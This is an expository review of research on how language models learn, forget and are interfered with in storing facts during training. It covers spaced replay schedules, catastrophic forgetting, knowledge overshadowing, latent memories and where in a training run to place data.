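The ease factor never falls below 1.3. A score below 3 counts as forgetting and resets the interval to one step. Otherwise the interval is 1 step after the first success and 6 after the second, and each later interval is the previous one multiplied by the ease factor and rounded up. A text that scores 5 every time would come due at successive intervals of 1, 6, 17, 50 and 150 steps.

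The team tested the method with Wikipedia text and computer code on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. For Wikipedia, the old and new sets each had 31,729 texts. Uniform replay drew a fifth of each batch at random from the old set and the rest from the new set. Hardest-first replay used the same shares but always chose the texts with the highest perplexity, to check whether attention to difficult texts could explain the results. SRT also set the old share at a fifth. The tests had 500 four-choice questions on old material and 500 on new, and these are the results for Wikipedia, rounded to whole percentages:

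| Training | TinyLlama, old | TinyLlama, new | Llama 3.2, old | Llama 3.2, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 13% | 50% | 40% |
| New text only | 12% | 17% | 43% | 42% |
| Uniform replay | 25% | 14% | 46% | 40% |
| Hardest-first replay | 27% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| SRT | 49% | 20% | 52% | 42% |

SRT also preserved other abilities. On a test of school mathematics, the Llama model scored 78% before the extra training, 39% after training on new text only, 7% after uniform replay and 77% after SRT. Atreya and colleagues attribute SRT's advantage over uniform replay to its schedule, since both methods use the same share of old text.

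The share of old text doesn't determine how many times the model sees each text. SRT brings back low-scoring texts sooner and postpones the others, so texts can differ in their number of exposures, the gaps between exposures and the time of the last one. To isolate the effect of the gaps, a control run would have to give each text as many reviews as it had under SRT, with the last one at the same step, but place the earlier reviews close together.

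The runs also seem too short for much spaced review. With 512 texts per batch and one pass through the new Wikipedia set, training would last about 80 steps. Old texts would fill a fifth of the places in those batches, or roughly 8,000, so at least three quarters of them could not have appeared at all. According to the paper's appendix, the questions came from articles outside the training text. Better scores therefore show that the model kept a broader ability to answer such questions, but not that spaced reviews strengthened its memory of facts in the reviewed texts.

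Several scores are hard to interpret as measures of memory. Random guessing on four-choice questions gives 25%, but TinyLlama scored 12% on old material after training on new text only. A model that had merely forgotten the facts should score near 25%, so the extra training may have damaged its ability to choose or format an answer. SRT scored 50% on old Wikipedia questions when a fifth of the text was old, but only 24% when a twentieth was old and 23% when just over a third was old. A benefit from spacing is unlikely to appear only at the middle setting. Each score on the broader tests came from a single training run, and repeated runs might differ considerably.

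TemporalWiki, an outside test that measures perplexity on the missing part of a factual statement, provides more direct evidence that SRT protects facts. The Llama model's average perplexity rose from 2,112 to 6,209 after training on new text only, but to 2,785 after SRT. Atreya and colleagues report no uniform-replay result for this test, however, so uniform replay might have protected the facts as well.

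### Spacing in prompts and retrieval stores

A language model can also use facts in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Sun and colleagues found much less evidence of their priming relationship when they put the same texts in the prompt instead of training on them. Results on repetition within a prompt therefore can't substitute for results on training.

Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J a list of facts such as "Paul has a guitar", repeated the list, and then asked a question. Janik put the phrase "Humpty Dumpty", repeated ten times, either between the two copies of the list or after the second. GPT-J recalled the facts better when the filler separated the copies. But that arrangement also put the second copy closer to the question, and GPT-J recalls the last items of a list particularly well, so recency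 could account for the whole difference.

A retrieval store keeps facts outside the model so they can be looked up when needed. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) simulated a store that represents each fact as a list of numbers and returns the fact whose list is most similar to the query. They stored 100 facts three times each, added 25,000 distractors and tested retrieval on simulated day 30. Each stored copy became noisier as it aged. The store returned the right fact 99% of the time when the copies were spread over two weeks, and 23% of the time when they were stored close together at the start.

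The order matches the human findings, but the noise rule always gives newer copies an advantage. The newest spaced copy was about two weeks old at the test, while every massed copy was 30 days old. Barman and colleagues say that the dominance of the latest copy may explain the whole effect. Massing all three copies on the date of the last spaced one would remove that advantage.

The effect also depends on the kind of store. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, repeated the experiment with several designs:

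| Where the facts are held | Massed | Widely spaced |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity-based store | 36% | 90% |
| Network of linked facts | 92% | 99.6% |
| Context of a 7-billion-parameter model | 100% | 0% |
| Keyword search | 100% | 100% |

When the facts were placed in the model's context, the filler between spaced repetitions pushed them too far from the question for the model to use them. Keyword search matches words regardless of a copy's age, so spacing could not affect its results. When spacing does help one of these systems, the benefit comes from how its designers made it store and lose information, and a model's parameters store and lose information differently.

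### How far the human findings carry over

The main finding in people is that spaced study improves recall when the delay since the last session is the same. No study has yet clearly shown this for facts in a model's parameters. Chai and Xiong found a large benefit from spacing repeats, but they measured prediction of new text, and the spaced repeats ended much closer to the test. In the Hubble runs, where the repeats ended at more similar times, shorter gaps went with better memory. Tirumala and colleagues found that spacing had almost no effect. Spacing may still help a model retain facts under untested conditions, such as gaps of a hundred steps compared with gaps of one.

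People also lose much less from a gap that is too long than from one that is too short. For models, the harm from long gaps is better documented. A model may retain little of a fact by the next exposure, whereas a person who relearns a list after a month usually needs less effort than the first time. Chai and Xiong's consecutive runs suggest that extreme massing can also harm models, though they did not measure recall of facts.

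No experiment has varied both the gap and the delay widely enough to show whether the best gap grows with the delay, as it does in people. If forgetting were the only process at work and the last exposure were fixed, the best gap would be zero at every delay. A best gap that changed with the delay would therefore be strong evidence for something like the fast and slow parts in the toy example. The same experiment could check for the crossover between immediate and later tests, which no study of facts in model training has yet established.

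The human memory pattern with the best support in language models is Jost's law, that the older of two equally strong memories fades more slowly. The roughly logarithmic forgetting curve has this property, and Yang and colleagues' articles seemed to become more resistant to forgetting with each repeated exposure. But an average curve can also flatten because the model forgets the most fragile facts first. In the theory in *The Price of Meaning*, memories that fade at different rates together produce a forgetting curve that none of them follows individually. To test Jost's law properly, an experimenter would have to bring an old and a new memory of comparable facts to the same log-probability, keep the learning rate constant and track how both fade.

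Recency and the risk of long gaps are safer guides for scheduling a model's training data than the intervals that work for people. Flashcard schedules lengthen the gap after each successful recall because practice makes a person's memory more durable. It is still unknown whether repeated exposures make a fact in a language model durable enough to justify the same schedule.

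## How learning other facts damages or blocks a fact

Most forgetting between exposures comes from training on other text, and some of that text does more damage than the rest. A sentence about the capital of Mali shares most of its wording with one about the capital of Burkina Faso, and the two facts probably depend on many of the same parameters. Learning one fact can damage the model's memory of the other. If one appears much more often, the model may also give that fact's answer to questions about the rarer one.

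### A simple memory in which facts overlap

A linear associative memory shows how this can happen in a single matrix, or grid of numbers. Each fact has a key *k*, a list of numbers that represents the cue, and a value *v*, a list that represents the answer. According to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026), Kohonen defined a memory of this kind in 1972. It adds up one term for each fact:

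*W* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + *v*₃*k*₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a grid whose entries multiply one number from the value by one number from the key. Multiplying *W* by a key reads the memory:

*Wk*₁ = *v*₁ + (*k*₂·*k*₁)*v*₂ + (*k*₃·*k*₁)*v*₃ + …

The products in brackets measure how much two keys overlap. For keys of length 1, the overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If the keys for the two capitals overlap by 0.3, the cue for Burkina Faso returns "Ouagadougou" plus 0.3 times "Bamako".

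Small overlaps also add up. Two random keys of 1,000 numbers typically overlap by about 0.03, positive or negative. If the memory holds 250 such facts, then recalling one of them picks up noise from the other 249 that is about half as large as the right answer (√(249 ÷ 1,000) = 0.50).

That noise would ruin an exact copy of the answer, but a language model only has to choose the highest-scoring answer from a list. The noise is spread over 249 wrong answers, and even the highest-scoring of them typically gets only about 0.1, while the right answer gets 1. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, show that for keys of length *d*, choosing the best answer raises the number of facts the matrix can hold from roughly *d* to roughly *d*², ignoring logarithmic factors. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives a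 more exact limit for large memories, reached when the number of facts times its natural logarithm equals *d*²/2. For keys of 1,000 numbers, that is about 46,500 facts.

The feed-forward layers of a transformer work in a similar way. The first part of each layer turns the model's representation of the text into something like a key, and a second matrix turns this key into an output. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) examined these keys and outputs in a small model trained on artificial facts. Prompts with the same answer had similar keys and outputs, while prompts for an unrelated fact had clearly different ones. The comparison is loose, because real models have many layers and learn their own keys. Nichani and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts in its attention layer instead of its feed-forward layer, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding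 that models without feed-forward layers could reach the same capacity as models with them.

Gradient training differs from simple addition because it changes the matrix in proportion to its current error. Suppose that each round of training continues until the memory returns the right answer to the cue it is being trained on. With two facts whose keys overlap by 0.3, the memory then returns:

| Latest training | Cue for fact 1 | Cue for fact 2 |
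|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | 1.00 of answer 1 | 0.30 of answer 1 |
| Fact 2 | 0.91 of answer 1, 0.30 of answer 2 | 1.00 of answer 2 |
| Fact 1 again | 1.00 of answer 1 | 0.91 of answer 2, 0.03 of answer 1 |
| Fact 2 again | 0.99 of answer 1, 0.03 of answer 2 | 1.00 of answer 2 |

Learning a second fact damages the first, but alternating between the two soon removes nearly all the interference. Alternating can't work if the two facts have identical keys, because each round of training then completely replaces the other fact's answer.

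### Damage from later training

McCloskey and Cohen described the severe form of this problem in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989). Catastrophic interference, now often called "catastrophic forgetting", occurs when a neural network trains on new material without the old and loses what it learned earlier.

Two studies from 2026 measured such losses in language models. Both took small, already pretrained models and trained them further on a small amount of text, so their results don't apply directly to pretraining, where each update mixes text on thousands of subjects.

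In the first, O'Neill and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter model an invented fact, followed by ten others in sequence, and then tested the first one again. They did this with 24 different original facts. For each fact, the training used either one repeated statement or 24 varied examples. These are the shares of questions about the original fact that the model still answered correctly under strict grading:

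| Training on the original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The training used for the later facts made a difference of about 38 percentage points. How the original fact was trained made no clear difference, so varying its wording did not protect it from the later facts.

One possible reason is that training on one repeated sentence changed the parameters more than the same number of steps on varied examples, which the team did not control for. Another is that repetition teaches the model to give the new answer to almost any question. O'Neill and colleagues used repeated statements to teach the model a longer sequence of twenty facts, then examined the facts on which it failed every question. According to the appendix, 225 of its 327 wrong answers contained material from a later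 fact, though the main text describes the same share as answers that gave the newest fact. The linear memory would produce such errors if the later fact's key overlapped with the keys for all the questions.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried to reduce interference by penalizing overlap between the updates for successive facts. Accuracy on harder questions about the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. This is weak evidence against overlap as the cause, because the measured overlap was already below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Also, updates in different directions can still affect the same answers.

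Some of the loss was part of a broader decline in the model's abilities. After the model was taught twenty facts with varied examples, its average score on a small set of unrelated tasks fell from 81% to 62%. It also became worse at using invented facts supplied in the prompt. A model with this damage would miss some questions about a fact even if its memory of that fact were intact.

People forgot less than the model did in the closest comparable experiment. Barnes and Underwood's participants could still give about half of their first responses after learning new ones to the same cues. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, the model kept less than a tenth of the facts when later statements were repeated, even though the facts had different subjects, which should have made them easier to keep apart. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but shared cues seem to matter less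 for the model than for people.

The second study, *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, trained a model for 100 passes over the Wikipedia pages of 100 people and places. The model's factual recall score, based on how many words of the correct answer appeared in the response, rose to 37–38% and then fell to 20–23%. The paper's other results imply a score of about 30% before training, so the model ended up worse than it began.

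Ordinary forgetting between exposures is unlikely to explain this collapse, because every pass repeated all the pages. It is more plausible that the training damaged the model generally, and it may have become worse at answering questions of any kind. Its accuracy on unrelated tests fell from 50% to below 30% within ten passes, and this training used plain documents after the model had learned to follow instructions. People who keep studying the same pages normally remember them better, so this result has no clear human counterpart.

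In the same paper, models also trained for ten passes on about 9,000 updated Wikipedia articles. They repeatedly learned and lost facts about frequently mentioned people and places, and learned little about less common ones. Even the less common names appeared in at least 1,000 documents of a public pretraining corpus, so they were far from the rarest.

### Whether old or new information wins

In the sequential training experiment, new facts tended to replace old ones. The opposite happens when a language model reads changing information in its prompt. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave models a stream of changing values for 46 categories, such as a visual art style that changed from impressionism to baroque. They then asked for either the first or the latest value in each category.

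When each category had three values, models averaged 94% both at recalling the first value and at recalling the latest. With 300 values, they recalled the first 25% of the time and the latest 3% of the time. All 39 models with complete results were better overall at recalling the first value, so proactive interference did more harm than retroactive interference. Larger models recalled the first value better, but size only weakly predicted how well they recalled the latest.

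Chattaraj and Raj call this the reverse of the usual human pattern. They note that the human result depends on the task, and Underwood's comparison of people tested after a day showed severe proactive interference. The prompts got longer as the number of values rose, so the added length may explain some of the decline.

These results concern attention to text in the prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Neither these results nor those from sequential training establish which kind of interference is stronger in pretraining. A shuffled corpus mixes exposures to two competing facts, so neither fact is simply the earlier or the later one. Their relative frequency may matter more than their order.

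### Frequent facts that overshadow rare ones

A model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea may answer Kim Jong Un, who is not a singer. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li et al., 2024) calls this knowledge overshadowing. One part of the question dominates, and the model answers as if the other part were missing.

The linear memory can produce this error. If the memory simply adds up exposures, it stores a fact with ten exposures ten times as strongly as a fact with one. If their keys overlap by 0.3, the cue for the rare fact returns 1 unit of its own answer and 3 units of the frequent fact's answer. At this overlap, the wrong answer is stronger whenever the frequent fact has more than about 3.3 times as many exposures. Error-driven training could eventually separate the two facts, but Nichani and colleagues proved that a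 simplified transformer first goes through a stage in which its answer depends only on the kind of question. Such a model, when asked for a country's capital, would at first choose among capitals without regard to the country.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured the effect with pairs of artificial statements. Both statements in a pair shared some words, but each had its own distinguishing words and its own answer. "Happy New" leads to "Year", for example, and "Happy Groundhog" to "Day". The team made one kind of statement 2 to 100 times as common as the other, trained models from scratch, and calculated:

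relative error rate = (probability of the common answer after the rare cue) ÷ (probability of the common answer after its own cue)

A rate of 0 means the rare cue never produces the common answer, and a rate of 1 means the model does not distinguish the cues at all. The rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of relative frequency:

*R* = *α* × log(*P* ÷ *P*₀)

Here *P* is the number of common statements for each rare one, and *α* and *P*₀ are constants. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore raises the error rate by as much as going from 5:1 to 50:1. The line must flatten eventually, because a probability can't exceed 1. The error rate also rose with the length of the shared wording relative to the distinguishing words. The fitted lines predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on more natural statements with an average error of 8% of the observed rate.

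By this account, a fact's recall depends on the number of exposures to similar facts as well as to the fact itself. A model could fail to recall a fact with 1,000 exposures if a similar one had 100,000, while a fact with 100 exposures and no close competitor might be easy to recall.

Zhang and colleagues also found more overshadowing in larger models, which seems to conflict with the evidence that larger models recall more rare facts. They suggest that larger models compress information more strongly and so merge rare cues with common ones. But their comparison mixed several model families, and their artificial datasets contained at most about 20 million tokens. In ordinary training, a larger model may gain more from its extra capacity than it loses to overshadowing.

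The closest human result is the fan effect, in which learning more facts about a concept mostly makes people slower to recall any one of them. A language model instead gives a wrong answer when other facts overshadow the right one. Related facts can also help, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where training on celebrity biographies made facts about other people easier for the model to recall.

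### Conflicting accounts of the same fact

Competition should be strongest when two sources give different answers to the same question. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,094 such questions from web documents that a quality filter would normally remove from training data. One question is when Mother Teresa was born. Some sources give 26 August 1910 and others 27 August, the day of her baptism. The researchers instructed the models to state every value they remembered from reputable sources.

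Kimi K3, the best of 32 models, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45%. To study the effect of exposure, Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each account in a public web corpus. They then estimated how the results changed when the number of documents for one account, on a logarithmic scale, rose by one standard deviation while the other stayed fixed. The changes are in percentage points, averaged over the models:

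| Account with more documents | Both accounts given | Only one given | Neither given, or a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common account | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| Less common account | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

A model is more likely to retain at least one answer when more documents give the common account, and more likely to retain both when more documents give the less common one. If exposures to the common account increase while exposures to the other stay the same, the share of complete answers falls slightly, which is consistent with interference. This fall is small compared with the benefit of more exposures to the less common account, so a lack of exposures may explain more of the omissions than interference does.

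These are correlations, and the corpus only approximates what each model trained on. Some documents probably discuss both accounts, which would teach the model to associate them. This may be why models gave both accounts 39% of the time for disagreements about measurements or estimates, but 18% of the time for conflicting reports. The death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, often appears as a range.

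A model may also leave out an account that it has retained. If it gives only 26 August for Mother Teresa's birth, it may have retained the other date but treat it as wrong. Without reasoning, a 2-billion-parameter model mentioned both 1817 and 1818 for Frederick Douglass's year of birth. With reasoning, it named only 1818 and attributed other dates to occasional variations in genealogical data.

Barnes and Underwood's experiment likewise showed that people can remember two answers to the same cue. But their participants had learned both lists thoroughly and in a known order, while a model's training data may contain one answer thousands of times and the other only twice.

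### Erased or only out of reach

When a model stops giving the right answer, its parameters may still contain some trace of the fact. O'Neill and colleagues found that facts their model could no longer use to answer any question had typically kept most of their gain in log-probability, so later facts had not fully erased them. But they did not show that the lost answers could be recovered.

Overshadowing gives more direct evidence that a model can hold information without using it. Zhang and colleagues removed words from a question to find which ones the model was ignoring, then lowered the scores of answers that were also likely without those words. On their own test, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 20.8% to 46.8% without changing any parameters. The model must therefore have already held the information needed for many of the right answers.

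Text that a model saw during pretraining can also seem to disappear and return. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied passages that they found only once in the training data of the models Pythia 1B and Amber 7B. They left out repetitive text, which is easy to predict. For each passage, they gave the model 32 tokens and counted the changes needed to turn its next 64 tokens into the original text.

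Between steps 10,000 and 43,000 of Pythia's training, individual passages became easier or harder to reproduce, with no overall trend towards forgetting. For some passages, the model's output needed more than 50 edits to match the text at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 later, apparently without another exposure. Duan and colleagues took the model from step 10,000, added small random changes to all its parameters, and kept the best of 200 attempts for each passage. This recovered many of the passages that would later reappear, but not passages the model had failed to memorize or had not yet seen. Generating 200 different continuations from the unchanged model did not recover the passages that would later reappear. The recoverable passages also had a lower loss, meaning the model already assigned them a higher probability.

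Later exposures to similar text could explain some of these results, because the search counted a passage as repeated only if at least 30 consecutive tokens matched. One published example is an automatic notice from an Ubuntu chat channel, which probably appeared many times in slightly different versions, and another is a website disclaimer. A model could get better at reproducing either one by training on near copies. The passages that returned were also a small minority, since the model had memorized very few of the passages at either of the first two points tested.

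The result doesn't contradict the large average losses that Banaei and colleagues measured after a single exposure, because a few passages can remain recoverable while most fade. Duan and colleagues also tested only whether a model could continue a passage word for word, so their findings may not apply to facts that a model must recall to answer a question.

Ebbinghaus's relearning method could test for such traces. An experimenter would train a language model on facts it had lost and on comparable new facts. If the model needed fewer exposures to learn the lost facts than the new ones, the earlier training would have left something useful behind, even if no question could reveal it.

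### What replay restores and costs

In the linear memory, alternating between two facts almost removed the interference between them. Replay applies the same principle by mixing earlier training text into later training, and it helps most when the new text differs from the old. Lin and colleagues' model recovered lost facts when they raised the learning rate and added ordinary pretraining text. Atreya and colleagues found that random replay protected some old knowledge, but scheduled review did better.

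Replay has less room to help in pretraining, because a shuffled corpus already mixes subjects. In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested replay by training GPT-2, a small model by current standards, on a shuffled mixture of two web datasets. Every 100 steps, the model also trained on a batch of earlier text. In a more intensive version, it trained on that batch five times, which increased computation by about 5%.

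The main test of recall supplied 32 tokens from a training passage and checked whether the model's continuation included the name that came next. The upper bound comes from a model that had just trained on the test passages:

| Training | Correct names per 1,000 passages |
|---|---|
| No replay | 5.27 |
| Replay of similar passages | 4.59 |
| Random replay | 5.50 |
| Intensive random replay | 5.45 |
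| Upper bound | 14.46 |

Random replay closed only about 2% of the gap between no replay and the upper bound, or about 45 more names recalled across around 200,000 test passages. Choosing old passages that resembled the current batch made recall worse, perhaps because it repeated a few subjects too often. Liao and colleagues did not compare replay with an equal amount of extra training on new text, so even the small improvement may come from the extra training itself.

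In a further experiment, they first trained a model intensively on selected passages and then continued ordinary pretraining. The advantage of more intensive initial training shrank over time. Returning to the passages every 1,000 steps, with five passes each time, worked better than 100 passes at the start. As in other comparisons of spaced and massed exposures, the reviews came much closer to the test than the initial passes did, so the result does not show that spacing itself helped.

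At a fixed training budget, replay also reduces the amount of new text the model trains on. If a fifth of each batch is old text, the model trains on a fifth less new text. The alternative is to limit how far the model can move from its earlier state. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* tested a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The penalty preserved unrelated skills, but with it the model learned almost none of the new facts.

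McClelland and colleagues' penguin network showed a similar trade-off between protecting old knowledge and learning quickly. A language model has nothing like the hippocampus to replay past experience during ordinary training, so its developers have to keep the old text and decide when to train on it again.

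## When in a training run facts should be taught

A developer with 50 documents that state a fact can train a model on them at the start of pretraining, spread them evenly throughout, save them for the end, or wait until pretraining is over. The model has less chance to forget the fact if the documents come at the end, because less training follows. But the learning rate is usually lowest then, so each exposure changes the model less, and later fine-tuning may erase a fact taught last.

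### At the start

A model may be unable to learn any facts about individual people in the first part of training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. Every sentence contained the person's full name, and the wording and order changed each time. They tested the model with sentence templates it had never seen for that person, so it could not succeed just by memorizing sentences.

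Learning had three phases. The model quickly learned general statistics, for example that the name of a city follows "is a native of". Its loss then stalled at the level of an ideal model that knows which answers are possible but nothing about any particular person. Only after this stall did it begin to learn who was born where. The length of the stall grew with the number of people, *N*:

steps until the stall ends = 0.43 × *N*^0.81

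This gives a stall of about 1,100 steps for 16,000 people and 5,900 for 128,000. With 128 biographies per step, each person would have appeared about nine times by the end of the shorter stall and six times by the end of the longer one. This fits one explanation from Zucchet and colleagues, that a model must see several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the attributes belong to them. The stall also appeared in models of other sizes and in one that used recurrence instead of attention.

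During the stall, the model's attention layers learn how much to draw on each earlier token when processing the current one. To recall a person's employer, the model has to draw on the person's name. It also needs this connection to learn who the employer is, because an error in predicting the employer can efficiently change how the model processes the name only if attention links the two.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation with a method called attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved copies along the way. They then trained a new model from the same initial parameters, but replaced its attention patterns with those a saved copy produced on the same text. With patterns from after the stall, the new model learned facts about people without stalling. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, because attention at those steps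 went mostly to words that indicate the type of attribute and not to names. Attention to names then rose throughout the stall.

They conclude that the finished model does not retain data it saw before the stall ended. This period is probably a small part of an ordinary pretraining run, since Gottesman and colleagues found that their model had learned many facts within its first 20,000 steps. Chang and colleagues found that exposures were equally effective from 177 billion tokens onward, but they tested no earlier model, so their finding doesn't rule out an earlier stall.

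### Starting with fewer people

The stall ends sooner if some people appear much more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues made the frequency of the *i*th person proportional to *i*^(−*α*), so that *α* = 0 gives everyone the same frequency and *α* = 1 gives Zipf's law. The stall was shortest when *α* was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. The model quickly sees enough repeated examples of the frequent people to form attention patterns that also work for everyone else.

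After the stall, the same imbalance slows learning because the rarest people appear only a few times. The best *α* therefore depends on how much of the run the stall takes up. It was higher with more people or fewer training steps.

A schedule that changes during training can avoid this trade-off. In the team's warm-up schedule, the model trained first on a subset of the people and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, it reached 94.92% accuracy. The best warm-ups at this size were long and used large subsets, so the team tested whether training only on a subset would work as well. A model trained on 83,000 people throughout learned 97.72% of their attributes, which is only 63.26% of the attributes of all 128,000.

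The warm-up also gives the people in the subset more exposures than the rest, so it changes frequency as well as timing. It mainly helps by preparing the model to learn facts about other people. This gives developers a reason to repeat a limited set of facts early in training, but not a reason to put rare facts there.

### In the middle and at the end

The Hubble models show what happens to text that appears in only one part of pretraining. Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or 48,000 updates, and inserted the same texts during one half or one quarter of each run. The average learning rates below follow from their published schedule:

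| Texts inserted during | Average learning rate | Updates left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.00035 | 36,000 |
| Second quarter | 0.00030 | 24,000 |
| Third quarter | 0.00016 | 12,000 |
| Last quarter | 0.00006 | 0 |
| First half | 0.00033 | 24,000 |
| Second half | 0.00011 | 0 |

In the four quarter-length runs, a text with 256 copies appeared about every 47 updates. The team tested checkpoints of each model at intervals of 2,000 updates. Memory for these texts rose while the insertions continued, peaked when they ended and then declined. This decline explains why first-quarter texts left no measurable memory in the finished model and last-quarter texts left more than texts spread over the whole run.

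The lack of later training more than made up for the smaller updates in the last quarter, when the learning rate was about a sixth of that in the first. Wei and colleagues, who were concerned with privacy and copyright, advise developers to put sensitive text early so that the model forgets it. The same evidence implies that facts worth keeping should not appear only early. Early exposures might still help when others follow, but this evidence does not test that because the texts did not appear again later. Larger models, which forget more slowly, might also retain more from the first quarter.

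### Before the learning rate gets too low

The very end of a run is not always the best time to teach a fact. Banaei and colleagues' figures imply that documents from early and late in their 50-billion-token stretch of training produced the same gain in the finished model, about 0.018 per token, so the weaker updates at the end cancelled out the advantage of being seen more recently.

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, developed a way to find a better position for data in a training run. They ran a finished model over its own training batches in the original order and measured the loss on each, called the re-evaluation loss. A lower loss meant that the model had retained that part of the run better. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they then trained ten 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion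 tokens, placing 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each model's run. Under all three schedules, the best position for the code-rich text was where the re-evaluation loss was lowest.

In one schedule, the learning rate fell to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run. The best position was before this drop, even though the ordinary training loss fell steadily after it. A formula for AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, helps explain the result. The final parameters are a weighted sum of all the updates, and update *i* has the weight:

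*c*ᵢ = *η*ᵢ*λ* × (1 − *η*ᵢ₊₁*λ*) × (1 − *η*ᵢ₊₂*λ*) × …

Here *η* is the learning rate at each step and *λ* is the strength of weight decay. The first term gives little weight to updates made at a low learning rate, and the remaining terms shrink older updates. An update just after the drop has about a hundredth the weight of one just before it.

The formula overstates the influence of early updates, because later training changes the model for which they were calculated. Bergsma and colleagues therefore combine the weight with a factor that rises over the run:

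predicted shape of the loss curve = 1 − *c*^*p* × *t*^*m*

In this formula, *t* is the fraction of training completed, and *p* and *m* are fitted constants. Before training begins, a developer can use the formula to choose when in the run to teach a fact.

When the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the best position for training text is slightly before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes the same pattern, and reports that models trained at a constant learning rate, or with only a tenfold decay, fit the last part of their data most closely. The Hubble models had a tenfold decay, which may be why text from their last quarter was retained so well. Bergsma and colleagues also continued pretraining a 3.9-billion-parameter model, and found that high-quality text worked better in the middle of this stage than at its end.

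These experiments measured loss on text and code, but learning facts may depend less on the learning rate. Gottesman and colleagues found no correlation between the learning rate, which fell during training, and how many facts the model learned. A small update may be enough when the right answer is already nearly the most probable one.

### Knowledge-rich text in a final phase

Many developers now save their best text for the end of pretraining or for mid-training. *MiniLingua* (2025) describes a small model for European languages that trained for 715,000 steps. In the last tenth of training, the developers lowered the learning rate to zero and used a data mixture with 30% high-quality text, which they had chosen after preliminary tests. The loss fell sharply in this phase, but they attribute the drop to the text being easier to predict, so it does not show that the model was learning facts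 faster.

Such a phase should help with long-tail facts because it makes exposures closer together as well as more recent. In the toy model of forgetting used earlier, a fact with 50 exposures spread over 250,000 steps has a gain of only 0.08*E* just before each new exposure, where *E* is the gain from one exposure. If all 50 come in the last 25,000 steps, the gap falls from 5,000 steps to 500 and the gain rises to 1.9*E*. The toy model uses a constant learning rate, so the real advantage would be smaller if the rate fell during the phase.

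The effect of a final phase of curated text depends on the learning-rate schedule. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) tested two schedules, each with and without extra curated text in the last 10% of training. One schedule kept the learning rate constant until that point and then lowered it, while the other lowered it gradually throughout the run. Adding curated text under the first schedule gave the best benchmark score of the four runs, 38.10, but under the second it lowered the score slightly. The developers suspect that the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new mixture.

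*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) supports this explanation with a much larger set of experiments, totaling more than 250 runs. In the main ones, a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens that included mathematical text. Each comparison kept the amount of mathematical text fixed, so mixing it with web text meant starting it earlier. For example, if mathematical text made up 10% of the additional training, it could fill the last tenth of that training or half of the last fifth.

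When the learning rate fell throughout the additional training, mixing in the mathematical text earlier gave a lower final loss on such text, but saving it all for the end worked better when the rate stayed constant. The best combinations kept the learning rate high when this text first appeared and lowered it only in the last 10% to 40% of the period that included it. This held in all 19 comparisons, including some with a mixture-of-experts model and with code in place of mathematics. In the Index SLM runs, the curated text arrived just as the learning rate began to fall, so introducing that text somewhat earlier might have helped more.

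None of these comparisons of final training phases tracked individual facts. Mathematical text also teaches methods that a model can apply to new problems, and the model may need fewer repeat exposures to retain a method than to retain an arbitrary birth date.

### After pretraining

Waiting until after pretraining to teach a model entirely new facts badly damages its existing knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues took a model that had learned facts about 64,000 people and fine-tuned it on 1,000 to 16,000 others. Its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse, although the model still answered some questions about the original people correctly.

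Part of the difficulty was that as soon as the model began to learn about people during pretraining, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. Fine-tuning had to undo these answers first, and it damaged old knowledge in the process. The attention patterns barely changed, and a small feed-forward network without attention behaved the same way, which suggests that the new facts disrupted the stored associations but not the model's way of looking them up.

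Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the lasting damage but did not prevent the initial drop. Even in the test with the least replay, which had 4,000 new people, a third of the biographies described the original people. With at least that much replay, the model still answered more than 90% of the questions about them correctly, so the damage appeared mainly in its loss.

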